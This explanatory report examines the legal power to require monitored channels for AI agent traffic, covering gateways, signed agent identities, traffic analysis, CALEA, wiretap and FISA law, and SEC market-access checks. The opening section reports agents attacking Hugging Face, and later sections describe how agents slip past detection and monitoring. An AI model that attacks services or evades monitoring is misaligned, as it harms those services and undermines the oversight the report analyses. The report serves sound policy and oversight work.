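# Legal power to require monitored channels for AI agent traffic

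## What a monitored channel for AI agents is, and what the law has to settle

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, websites or other agents with limited human involvement. Its traffic is the requests, messages and files it sends and receives. A government that wants to know what agents are doing could order the companies that run them to route this traffic through a channel where someone records or inspects it. Such an order would be a monitored-channel mandate, and no country other than China appears to have anything close to a general duty of this kind. Similar but older duties cover telephone networks, securities trading, drones and trucks, and governments hold newer powers over communications companies and AI developers that they might try to extend to agent traffic. The issue became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked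 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

What the law can require depends a good deal on who can already see the traffic. The easiest way to find that out is to follow one agent through a purchase.

### One purchase, from the instruction to the payment

An architecture firm tells its agent to buy a computer monitor for less than $400. The firm is the operator, or deployer, because it runs the agent, although another company developed the agent's language model. The agent's software works in a loop. It sends the instruction to the model, the model replies with an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action.

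Nearly everything that leaves the firm's computer is encrypted with TLS, which web browsers also use. TLS protects a message as it travels between the two ends of a connection, but both ends can read it, so each company in the chain can read its own part of the purchase. An outsider on the line, such as an internet provider or an agency with a tap, sees only metadata, such as addresses and timing. Without encryption, the outsider could read whatever the company at the end of that line can read.

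| Place | What the party there can read | What an outsider sees on the encrypted line |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's computer | The instruction, the model's replies, every tool call and result | Which addresses the computer contacts, when, and how much it sends |
| Model provider | The instruction and whatever the software feeds back to the model, usually including tool results | A connection to the provider or a reseller, with message sizes and timing |
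| Cloud host, if the agent runs on a rented machine | Addresses, timing and volume; content too if the host also supplies the model | Connections in and out of a data centre with many customers |
| Tool server | The calls addressed to it and its own answers | A connection to the server, or nothing if the tool runs on the agent's machine |
| Website | Pages requested, forms filled in, the visitor's address and browser name | The site's address and often its name |
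| Payment service | The authorisation to pay, the amount, the merchant | A connection to the payment service |

The model provider has the widest view of any outside company, because the agent loop keeps returning results to the model. The provider can easily lose that view, because in most agent software one setting changes the route by which the agent reaches a model. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists five routes: the developer's own interface, a cloud platform that resells the model, an aggregator that offers hundreds of models at one address, a relay under an arbitrary domain name, and a model on the operator's own machine, which produces no external traffic.

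A tap on the firm's line can also miss an agent's tool calls. Many agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI developer Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP tool server may be on the internet, but it may also run on the same machine as the agent, in which case the calls pass between two programs without crossing a network. A log written by the agent's own software would still capture those calls.

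At the payment stage, designers have deliberately split the record among several parties. AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, gives separate roles to the shopping agent, the merchant and the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes how a purchase works when no human is present at the checkout. The firm approves an "open" mandate in advance, which sets limits and contains the agent's public key. The agent later assembles a cart and signs a "closed" mandate for it. It shows the payment mandates to the credential provider and the checkout mandates to the merchant, in line with AP2's principle that each party sees only the data its role requires. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a checkout in which permission to pay is likewise limited to one merchant and one session, with a maximum amount and an expiry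 date. Such records could prove that the firm allowed the agent to spend up to $400 at a particular shop, but they would contain nothing about the pages the agent read before it chose. A government that wants a full record has to join the records of several companies or put a checkpoint where all the traffic passes.

### Traffic data and content

Communications law in many countries distinguishes traffic data (who contacted whom, when, from where, and how much they sent) from content (the substance of the message), and protects content more strongly. In the example, the traffic data would show a connection to the model provider at 10:02 and another to the shop at 10:04, while the content would include the $400 limit.

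This distinction is hard to apply to agents. An MCP message names the tool it calls, and that name both works as an address and reveals what the agent is doing. A legislature that wants only traffic data collected has to decide whether tool names count as traffic data.

An observer can also learn about an encrypted message's contents without decrypting it. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers inferred the topic of a conversation with a language model, and reconstructed text, from the sizes of encrypted replies. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,114 agent runs across 20 tasks, including cyberattacks in isolated environments. They tested 13 existing analysis methods using only features such as packet size, direction and timing, with the addresses masked. The best method identified which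 of five scenarios a run belonged to 72.7% of the time.

All 13 methods scored above 90% at telling malicious runs from benign ones, but a program that called every run benign would also have scored 90%, because 189 of the 209 test runs were benign. Seven of the methods found fewer than half of the malicious runs. One of the stronger ones caught 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged about 1% of the benign runs. Twenty malicious runs are a small sample, and a real observer would also know the addresses. Still, the results matter to a legislature because traffic data reveals enough about an agent's work to raise a privacy problem, yet most current methods would be unreliable at using it to detect malicious runs.

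Outsiders can also see less of a connection than they used to. A TLS connection has traditionally begun by sending the website's name unencrypted. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, which the RFC Editor announced in March 2026, sets out a way to encrypt that name. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Unencrypted address lookups and the server's internet address can still reveal the site, but where many sites share one provider, the name was the main explicit clue. As this kind of encryption spreads, a government that wants to observe agents will depend more on the companies at the ends of the connection and less on the carriers in between.

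### Agent channels

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) proposed the agent channel, a path that keeps agents' dealings with a service, such as a shop or a bank, separate from other digital traffic. They addressed the proposal mainly to researchers and developers who might build such channels, and did not present it as a legal duty. The main uses they describe include monitoring and containment. For example, if a worm spread from one language-model agent to another, a service could close its agent channel and leave the human one open.

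A designer has to choose what the channel consists of and how to get agents into it and keep them there. The channel can be a software interface or protocol, such as a special interface that a shop offers to agents, or dedicated network infrastructure, such as a reserved block of internet addresses or separate routing systems. To make operators prefer the channel, a service could limit the rate of requests on its human pages and set a looser limit for agents in the channel. It could also detect visitors who click faster than people do, then monitor them more closely or give them less access. Chan and colleagues regard this treatment as a channel in effect, even without a separate interface.

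They also name two weaknesses. Too few agents may use the channel, in which case monitoring would miss incidents and a shutdown would leave many agents running. Agent traffic is also hard to separate from other software traffic, partly because agents write programs that contact services on their own. They consider the second weakness tolerable, since the channel's rules would apply to the other software as well. That seems right for stopping a worm, but it is harder to accept in a legal mandate. The channel would then record people and companies that run no agent, and a court would have to include them when weighing the interference with privacy.

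Evidence since then suggests the weakness in coverage is serious. Chan and colleagues expected demand for agent channels partly because agents struggled with pages made for humans, but they warned that this advantage might not last. By May 2026, *FP-Agent* (2026) described browsing agents that can handle changing pages and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out. Websites cannot distinguish many of these agents from people by internet address and browser name. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found only seven with published, stable browser-name strings and address ranges that a website could check. Of the 30, six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome users, and one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

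Better detection helps only partly. Canale and Soulis ran 12 synthetic agents on a Windows workstation alongside other software, including "behavioural twins", the same programs connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. A detector that also checked the identity of the remote service flagged none of them and found every agent in most runs, although it missed an intermittently active agent in about two scans in three. The test was small, and the detector ran on the one machine tested, where neither an internet provider nor a government agency can normally look. A mandate would therefore have to rely on operators, who know what they run, to declare their agents.

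### Signed identities and gateways in 2026

The usual methods for identifying software on the web and setting rules for it are voluntary or easy to fake. Srinivasan (2026) points out in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* that robots.txt, the file where a website states its rules for bots, is not binding, and that any program can identify itself as the Chrome browser.

Web Bot Auth replaces the claim with a signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an IETF working draft, describes the procedure. The agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs its request with the matching private key and attaches the address. The website fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the website's owner knows that whoever signed the request holds the private key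 for a public key published at that address.

The draft states that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The signature need not cover the body of the request, so by default it does not prove what the agent submitted. A provider can also abandon one address and set up another. The owner learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request. In *The age of agents*, Cloudflare adds its own conditions for what it calls signed agents. End users must direct them, the platform on which they browse must sign the requests, and they must comply with Cloudflare's policy. Even then, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) observes, an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, so the signature does not show that a language model took part.

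The larger gap is legal. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The missing step is linking the agent to a person or company, which Chan and colleagues call identity binding. They stress that the identity need not be public, because an intermediary could hold it and release it to authorised parties.

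A website can already refuse unsigned requests, even without a statute on agents. Srinivasan argues that US computer-fraud law might then apply to an operator that evades the check, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that liability depends on whether someone got past a gate, and a signature check is a better gate than a written request to stay out. This argument helps individual owners protect their own sites, but it doesn't give a government a general view of agents.

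Gateways come closer to a monitored channel. In the simplest arrangement, an agent connects directly to each of its tool servers. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes a gateway that replaces those connections with a shared control point. The agent connects only to the gateway, which forwards each call to the right server. This is done mostly for practical reasons, such as spreading the load and applying one policy to all tools. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven gateways for MCP and divides existing designs into those that show the agent a full list of tools at the start and those that make it search for the tools it needs. Because the agent's connection ends at the gateway, the gateway can hold tool calls in readable form, and its owner can record or refuse them. Similar products sit between the agent and the model.

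A tool gateway still misses whatever does not go through it. If the architecture firm's agent opens the shop's page in a browser on the firm's computer, or starts a local tool that isn't connected to the gateway, the log will not include that action. To prevent these gaps, the firm has to block the other routes.

### Five duties

Proposals for "monitoring" or "traceability" of agents can mean any of five obligations, and they would change the firm's purchase in quite different ways.

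- Under a logging duty, the firm keeps a record of what its agent did. The traffic may take any route.
- Under an identification duty, the agent declares itself to the shop, for example with a signature. Nobody need keep a record.
- The firm may have to pass the traffic through a checkpoint that it runs itself, such as a gateway on its own network. Its own staff decide who looks at the log.
- A third party or the state may run the checkpoint instead. The firm then loses control over who reads the traffic, and its agent stops working if the checkpoint fails or refuses a request.
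- Under an access duty, the firm or one of its suppliers gives the authorities traffic when they present a lawful order. Where the law also requires it to build its systems so that it can comply, this is a capability duty.

Only the checkpoint duties require a monitored channel. The others are easy to mistake for such a requirement because a single product can satisfy several duties. A firm can use a gateway to comply with a logging law, but it could also comply by having the agent's software write a log file to the firm's own disk. A capability duty can come close to a checkpoint duty in practice, because a supplier that must be able to produce readable traffic may have to route it through a place where the supplier can read it.

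### Four legal questions

The same four questions apply to each law or proposal that might support such duties.

A regulator needs authority from a legislature or a constitution to require a monitored channel. A statute may explicitly order a particular channel, or an agency may read a general statute broadly, though the courts may reject that reading. A bill such as the American AI AGENT Act gives no power until a legislature passes it.

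The law has to settle whom the power covers. The purchase of one monitor involved an operator, a model provider, perhaps a cloud host, and several companies after that. A law written for telephone carriers may cover the firm's internet provider but nobody who can read the content, and a law written for "AI developers" may not cover the firm.

The law has to settle who may read the traffic and on what conditions. A log that only the firm's own staff can open is a much smaller intrusion than a live copy at a ministry, even if both contain the same data. The rules may differ for traffic data and content, and they should specify whether the reader needs a court order and whether one agency may pass the material to another.

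The law has to settle which rights limit the power to require monitored channels. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but an administrative search (an inspection for regulatory purposes) may not need a warrant if it meets set conditions. European courts ask whether an interference with privacy is proportionate, meaning suitable for its aim, necessary and not excessive. The rights that count include those of the firm's clients and correspondents, whose letters and drawings may pass through the agent's traffic without their knowledge.

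### Why access to records does not bring control of the path

The power to obtain a company's records does not by itself let a government tell the company to route traffic so that better records exist. Suppose a court orders the architecture firm to hand over its gateway log for 3 May. If the firm has a gateway, it complies. If it has none, it can truthfully reply that there is no such log, and an order to produce records gives the court no ground to make the firm install a gateway. Similarly, under the US Stored Communications Act, the government may ask a communications provider to preserve records for 90 days while it seeks a court order, but the request covers only records already in the provider's possession.

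A duty to send agent traffic through a monitored channel goes further than an order for records. It applies to all the traffic it covers, before anyone suspects anything, whereas an order for records typically names an account or an event. The duty makes other routes unlawful, which for agents could mean a ban on local tools and local models, or a rule that their calls must leave the machine for inspection. It costs money and changes products. It also creates a collection of data that would not otherwise exist and that could be leaked or misused. A statute that authorises demands for records does not address these effects, so the duty needs its own grant of power, and courts have to weigh the rights afresh.

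An agency could argue that its power to make record-keeping rules includes some control over how companies make the records. This argument has some force, because such rules can set format, timing and retention, and a strict enough format might make a gateway the only practical way to comply. But the operator would still choose the gateway, run it and be free to replace it. The argument gets weaker the more a rule governs who holds the traffic rather than the form of the record.

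US federal law had allowed telephone wiretaps under court order since 1968. In 1994, Congress passed a separate statute, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), to require carriers to build networks on which they could carry out those orders.

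## Interception-ready networks under the US law CALEA

Police could once listen to a telephone call by tapping the copper wire that ran to the caller's home. Digital and encrypted signals made this much harder, and some carriers could no longer carry out valid wiretap orders. Congress responded with the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), which lists what a telecommunications carrier's network must be able to do.

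When an order names a subscriber, the carrier must be able to isolate that person's communications and let the government intercept them in transit. It must also be able to supply "call-identifying information", which shows where a communication came from and where it went, if that information is reasonably available. It must deliver both unobtrusively, in a form that the government can transmit to its own premises, and protect the communications that the order doesn't cover.

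CALEA requires carriers to be able to intercept traffic, but permission to listen comes from other statutes, mainly the 1968 wiretap law and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. An employee of the carrier must activate any interception inside its switching premises, and may do so only under a court order or other lawful authorisation. If no order names a subscriber, no one records that subscriber's traffic for the government.

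The Act does not authorise law enforcement agencies to require a specific design or to prohibit a carrier from adopting a particular service or feature. Industry bodies write the technical standards, and a carrier that follows them complies with the law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can set standards if someone petitions it because the industry's are missing or deficient. CALEA therefore does not authorise the FBI to require that all agent traffic pass through one approved gateway.

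A carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's message unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt the message. Under a court order, the architecture firm's internet provider would have to hand over the agent's encrypted traffic and its metadata, but would not have to decrypt the traffic.

Congress also limited carriers' costs. It authorised $500 million for the transition and required the government to pay for changes to most equipment that carriers had installed by the start of 1995. For newer equipment, a carrier can ask the FCC to find that compliance is not reasonably achievable. If the FCC agrees and the Attorney General declines to pay the extra cost, the law treats the carrier as compliant. A court may enforce the Act only if law enforcement has no reasonable alternative, such as using another carrier's facilities.

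### How the FCC extended the Act to broadband

CALEA covers telecommunications carriers and excludes "information services", which it defines as offering a capability for generating, storing, processing or retrieving information "via telecommunications". A company is a carrier if it transmits or switches communications "as a common carrier for hire". Under the "substantial replacement" clause, the FCC can also treat a company as a carrier if it finds that the company provides a switching or transmission service, that the service replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service, and that doing so is in the public interest.

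In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to decide whether internet companies had to comply with CALEA. The FCC ruled in 2005 that the law covered broadband providers that ran their own transmission facilities, and providers of internet telephony (VoIP) that connects with the ordinary telephone network. According to the summary in the Federal Register (2005), the FCC thought it enough for a service to replace any part of what an individual subscriber had used a telephone line for. Broadband replaced dial-up internet access, and VoIP replaced ordinary voice calls.

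The information-services exclusion was a harder obstacle, because the FCC had already classified broadband as an information service under the Communications Act. The FCC now reasoned that CALEA could cover part of a hybrid service. It would apply to a broadband company's switching and transmission, but not to its email storage, web hosting or address lookups. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006) gave the companies until 14 May 2007 to comply and left the standards to industry for the time being.

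Universities and other groups sued, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's order by two votes to one in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). Judge Sentelle's majority opinion relied on *Chevron* (1984), a Supreme Court decision that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. He noted that CALEA, unlike the Communications Act, has a substantial-replacement clause that expressly leaves a decision to the FCC. CALEA also differs in excluding companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, which suggests that the Act can cover some of a company's services but not others. He added that CALEA is a law-enforcement statute, whereas Congress had passed the 1996 amendments to the Communications Act largely to deregulate, so the same words could reasonably have different effects in the two statutes.

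Judge Edwards replied in dissent that information services are by definition offered "via telecommunications", so the exclusion would exempt nothing if the FCC could split off the telecommunications part and regulate it. He argued that the FCC's own example, email storage, failed because storage without any transmission is no longer a service offered via telecommunications. He would have accepted the extension to VoIP, which does exactly what a telephone does and which the FCC had never called an information service. For broadband, he thought the FCC should ask Congress for a new statute. Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, also thought the ruling went against what Congress had intended, according to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*.

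Edwards seems to have the better reading of the exclusion, but under *Chevron* the majority only had to find the FCC's reading reasonable.

### The definitions applied to agents

CALEA doesn't cover the architecture firm that operates the agent. The firm carries nobody else's messages, so it is not a common carrier, and it provides no switching or transmission service that the FCC could treat as a replacement for telephone service.

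A model provider receives an instruction and returns a language model's reply; it does not transmit messages between customers. It offers a capability for generating and processing information via telecommunications, which is close to the statute's description of an information service. The FCC's hybrid theory would do little to bring the provider under CALEA, because the theory reaches only switching and transmission, which a model provider usually buys from someone else. If an agent telephones a supplier over a VoIP line, the VoIP company may have CALEA duties for the call, but the model provider has none.

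The closest case under CALEA is a company whose network forwards offers and files from one firm's agent to another's, and deciding whether the law covers it takes several steps.

1. The company arguably switches or transmits electronic communications, so it passes the opening test.
2. It is a common carrier only if it offers to carry messages for the public generally. A network that chooses its members and negotiates terms with each of them probably does not.
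3. If it isn't a common carrier, the FCC would have to find that it replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service. On its generous 2005 reading, the FCC could argue that agents now place orders that a firm's staff used to phone in. But broadband and VoIP replaced the line and the call themselves, while an agent network typically runs over a broadband connection that CALEA already covers.
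4. The FCC would also have to find that coverage is in the public interest. Law enforcement's needs weighed heavily in 2005 and presumably would again.
5. The network would then invoke the exclusion. Information services include "electronic messaging services", which CALEA defines as software-based services for sharing data and other information among computing devices that the senders or recipients control. A network for agents fits this description well. The fit is less certain if the network company itself hosts the agents, since the customers may then not control the devices.

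The operator of a network that serves only one company's agents has a further defence, because CALEA does not apply to equipment that supports private networks. However, the FCC's 2005 order covered providers of the facilities that connect a private network to the internet. The law firm K&L Gates took the 2006 decision as a sign that the court might reject a later attempt to impose CALEA on private operators' own gateway routers.

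CALEA therefore applies most clearly to companies that carry agent traffic in encrypted form, and it does not cover the companies that can read that traffic, including the operator and the model provider.

### What *Loper Bright* changes

The FCC would find it harder to repeat its 2005 success because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider an agency's reasoning, but they may not accept its reading merely because the statute is ambiguous.

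The decision does not undo the coverage of broadband and VoIP. The Supreme Court said it was not calling into question earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron*, and later courts need a special reason to overturn them. It also recognised that Congress can give an agency discretion, in which case a court decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. CALEA's replacement clause seems to give such discretion, because it depends on what "the Commission finds". Courts might still give considerable respect to a Commission finding that an agent network had replaced part of the telephone system.

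The information-services exclusion has no such wording, so a court would interpret it without deferring to the FCC. The 2006 majority quoted an earlier opinion in which the judges admitted that they might have preferred the challenger's argument if they had been reading the statute afresh. A court that reached that view today would have to rule against the agency. In January 2025 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit relied on *Loper Bright* to hold that broadband is an information service under the Communications Act, which defines the term almost as CALEA does. The ruling did not change CALEA's coverage, but it suggests how a court may read CALEA's exclusion without deference.

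Edwards also warned that Congress does not use an obscure clause to give an agency authority over a question of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court has since strengthened this principle, notably in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). A court would probably strike down an FCC order applying CALEA to model providers on the basis of the exclusion alone. The FCC would have a more plausible case for applying CALEA to a common carrier for agent messages, but a general mandate for agents would need a new statute.

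### Orders that compel help in a particular case

A company outside CALEA may still have to help with a particular investigation. Under the 1968 Wiretap Act, a judge who authorizes investigators to intercept content in transit can direct a communications provider, "landlord, custodian or other person" to supply the information, facilities and technical assistance that the interception requires. To get the order, investigators must show probable cause that someone is committing a crime the Act covers and explain why ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the judge can extend it.

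That phrase is broad enough to cover a model provider and probably an agent operator. If the architecture firm were the suspect, investigators would naturally go to its model provider, which could copy the agent's messages without alerting the firm. If the firm were a victim that wanted to cooperate, it could consent to the interception of its own agent's messages, and investigators would not need a wiretap order under federal law.

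The duty to assist has limits. In *Company v. United States* (2003), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected an order that let the FBI listen to people in a car through its built-in emergency-call system. The court accepted that the Wiretap Act could apply to the company that ran the system. But the Act requires wiretaps to interfere with the service as little as possible, and the customer could not use the emergency service while the FBI was listening. By the same reasoning, a model provider might have to copy an agent's messages but could object to rerouting them in a way that stopped the agent from working.

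Investigators who want only traffic data can use a separate law on "pen registers", devices that record addressing information. A government lawyer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing investigation, which is much easier than showing probable cause. The low standard gives investigators a reason to define addressing information broadly, and the tool name in an MCP message would be an obvious candidate to include.

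The Stored Communications Act governs records and messages that a provider already holds. It applies to services that let users send or receive communications or that store or process data for the public. The government can get basic subscriber details with a subpoena. It needs a court order for other records, based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to an investigation. It generally gets a warrant for content, partly because the Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Fourth Amendment requires one for stored email.

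A model provider that processes prompts for paying customers plausibly offers a processing service under the Act. This is less clear if its terms also let it use the prompts for its own purposes, such as training, because the provisions on processing services protect content that the provider may access only to store or process it for the customer. The architecture firm provides no such service to the public, so investigators who want the log on the firm's own disk would use an ordinary subpoena or search warrant.

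Of these powers, a wiretap order is the closest to a recording duty, because it captures messages even if nobody planned to keep them. But it covers only specified targets for a limited time.

### Foreign targets and Section 702

Section 702 of FISA gives intelligence agencies a broader power, which they can use without individual warrants. They may target non-Americans they reasonably believe to be outside the United States. Each year the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the categories of information they may seek and the procedures they must follow. The agencies then choose the targets and order American providers to help. Grayer (2026), in *FISA*, describes two forms of this help. Telephone and internet companies give access to communications crossing the internet's main lines, and email providers hand over the communications of a specific address.

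The agencies could not lawfully target the architecture firm if it is American, but they could target a foreign operator whose agent uses an American model and order the model provider to supply that operator's prompts and replies. In doing so, they would also collect the words of any American who corresponded with the agent.

In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider, after the surveillance court had ruled that one company did not qualify. The definition already covered telecommunications carriers and companies that transmit, store or process communications for others. Congress added any other "service provider" with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. It exempted places that are primarily hotels, homes, restaurants or community facilities.

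Most model providers probably fell within the older definition. The new wording makes it easier to include a data centre that hosts agents or a contractor that maintains a tool gateway. A literal reading might even include the architecture firm, which sells a service and has access to its own router. The Justice Department told senators that it would use the addition only for the type of provider in the court case, but the statute does not contain that limit.

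Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, a day after the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports. Collection has continued because the law lets the agencies act under the court's existing approval until it expires. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702* gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027. Congress has been considering whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill and had not decided as of 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

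Providers remain legally bound in the meantime, but before the lapse telecommunications carriers warned that they might stop collecting because of possible liability (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears*, 2026). Advocates on all sides expected court challenges by companies to fail in the end, although some lawmakers feared a gap in collection while the cases ran (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). The director of national intelligence testified that by late November the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected (cited in Banner and Backbone).

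### Salt Typhoon and the security cost of built-in access

A system that lets a carrier isolate and copy a subscriber's messages is also useful to a spy who gets into the carrier's network. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had entered American carriers' networks. The hackers might have had access for months or longer to the systems the carriers used to answer lawful requests for communications data.

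The following month the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that the intruders had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They said the intruders had also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could learn from such information whom American investigators were watching.

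Critics of CALEA took the intrusions as proof that nobody can build interception access that only the police can use. In an earlier case in Greece, unknown intruders used interception functions in Vodafone's exchanges in 2004 and 2005 to tap more than 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's.

Defenders of the law reply that the fault lay in the carriers' ordinary security. Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, said that in one case the hackers had taken over a single administrator account with access to more than 100,000 routers. Carriers would need routers and call records even if CALEA did not exist, so repealing it would not have kept the intruders out. Defenders also note that the Act requires a carrier's employee to activate each interception, and they argue that the government should enforce such safeguards better. They add that without built-in access,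 police would lose judge-approved wiretaps or have to break into suspects' devices.

In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA already requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. In November 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling, saying it had misread the statute. The withdrawal weakens the argument that CALEA itself requires carriers to secure their interception systems.

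CALEA's defenders are probably right that the law did not cause the Salt Typhoon break-in, since the public evidence does not show that the intruders got in through the wiretap systems. The critics are still right on the narrower point that those systems gave the intruders more to take. A monitored channel for agents could give intruders much more. CALEA's interception systems are meant to copy the communications of people named in an order, whereas a checkpoint that recorded the content of all agent traffic would hold every operator's instructions and files, and often the passwords its agents use.

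## Compulsory checkpoints and recorded channels in US financial markets

CALEA lets the carrier choose a message's route, but US securities law is stricter about orders to buy or sell shares. Since 2011, these orders have had to pass through checks controlled by a licensed broker before reaching an exchange. Software generates much of this traffic, so the rule is probably the closest working American example of a monitored-channel mandate. Brokers must also preserve their business messages and report every order to a central database, and those duties have had quite different costs and legal problems.

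### Checks before an order reaches the market

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires members of a stock exchange to be registered brokers or dealers (both called "brokers" below). Everyone else trades under a broker's identifier. By 2010 some brokers offered "sponsored access", in which a customer such as a high-speed trading firm used the broker's identifier but sent its orders straight to the exchange. If nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange, traders called this unfiltered or "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for the trades but might not know about them.

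The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, ended unfiltered access with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that such access made up 38% of average daily trading in US shares. It also gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

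Under the rule, a broker's systems must do the following before an order enters the market:

- reject it if it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit;
- reject it if its price or size is out of bounds, or if it looks like a duplicate;
- block it if it would break a rule that applies before entry, such as a trading halt, or if the customer may not trade that security;
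- accept it only from people and accounts that the broker has approved.

The broker's surveillance staff must also receive an immediate report of each completed trade. The SEC requires controls that are "reasonably designed" but does not set the limits itself, so a broker for small investors can use different controls from a broker for high-speed traders.

The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may buy the software from a vendor, but it may not rely on a customer's promise to check its own orders. Under a narrow exception, a customer that is itself a registered broker may take over specific regulatory checks by written contract if it knows the final customer better, but the first broker stays responsible. Some commenters wanted the exchanges to do the checking, because an exchange would treat all orders alike. The SEC let brokers use the exchanges'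 tools but left brokers responsible for the checks. Some brokers still hand over too much control. *Market Access Rule*, from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises brokers, describes firms that let a trading venue set their financial limits without their involvement.

A trading firm without a licence can send its algorithm's orders to the exchange only through a broker, a third-party checkpoint that can refuse them.

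The SEC's first draft of the rule covered only brokers that were members of an exchange or subscribers to an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches orders. Some of these venues also accepted subscribers that were not brokers, whose orders would have gone unchecked. The final rule requires the broker that runs the venue to check those orders.

The SEC estimated that the rule would apply to 1,375 brokers and cost them about $114 million to set up and $113 million a year to run. Small firms objected that the extra step would slow their orders and make some trading strategies useless. The SEC accepted that the rule might raise trading costs and drive some small brokers to merge, but it thought the protection against disorderly markets justified the rule.

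The SEC's legal basis is firm. Section 15(c)(3) of the Exchange Act forbids brokers from trading in violation of SEC rules on their "financial responsibility and related practices". Because Congress expressly left the content of those rules to the SEC, a court applying *Loper Bright* would mainly check whether the agency had stayed within that authority. The FCC has no comparable authority over companies that run AI agents.

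### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a large broker, lost control of its trading software. The SEC (2013) traced the failure to a function that Knight had stopped using but left in its order router. Knight made the function defective in 2005 when it moved a section of the router's code. In late July 2012, it installed new code in the router. A technician missed one server, and no colleague checked the work, according to Feldman, in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

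When the market opened on 1 August, some customer orders triggered the old function, which could not tell when an order had been filled and so kept sending more. In 45 minutes the router sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

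Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at the last point before orders left for the market, such as comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Knight had capital limits, but it had not connected the account that received the unwanted trades to the automatic controls on the firm's total exposure. It also lacked adequate procedures for installing code and for responding to a serious incident. In its annual review, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In the first case under the rule, Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying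 the findings.

Knight's failure shows that the position of a checkpoint matters. Its risk controls did not cover its router's final step. The missing comparison would probably have caught the fault within seconds, so the failure does not show that checkpoints are useless. An agent gateway that reviewed the operator's instruction but not the resulting tool calls would have the same weakness, since an agent stuck in a loop can turn one harmless instruction into thousands of requests.

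Knight's own loss was also nearly 40 times its penalty, so brokers had a strong reason to improve their controls whatever the SEC did. An AI agent's mistakes may mainly harm strangers, and its operator would then have less reason to build good checks unless the law made the operator pay for that harm.

### How a duty to keep records confined staff to recorded channels

Section 17(a) of the Exchange Act lets the SEC require brokers to make, keep and report records. Rule 17a-4 requires a broker to preserve, for at least three years, the communications it sends and receives "relating to its business as such". A similar rule under the Investment Advisers Act covers investment advisers. As written, both rules require firms to keep records but name no approved application, so each firm can choose how its staff communicate.

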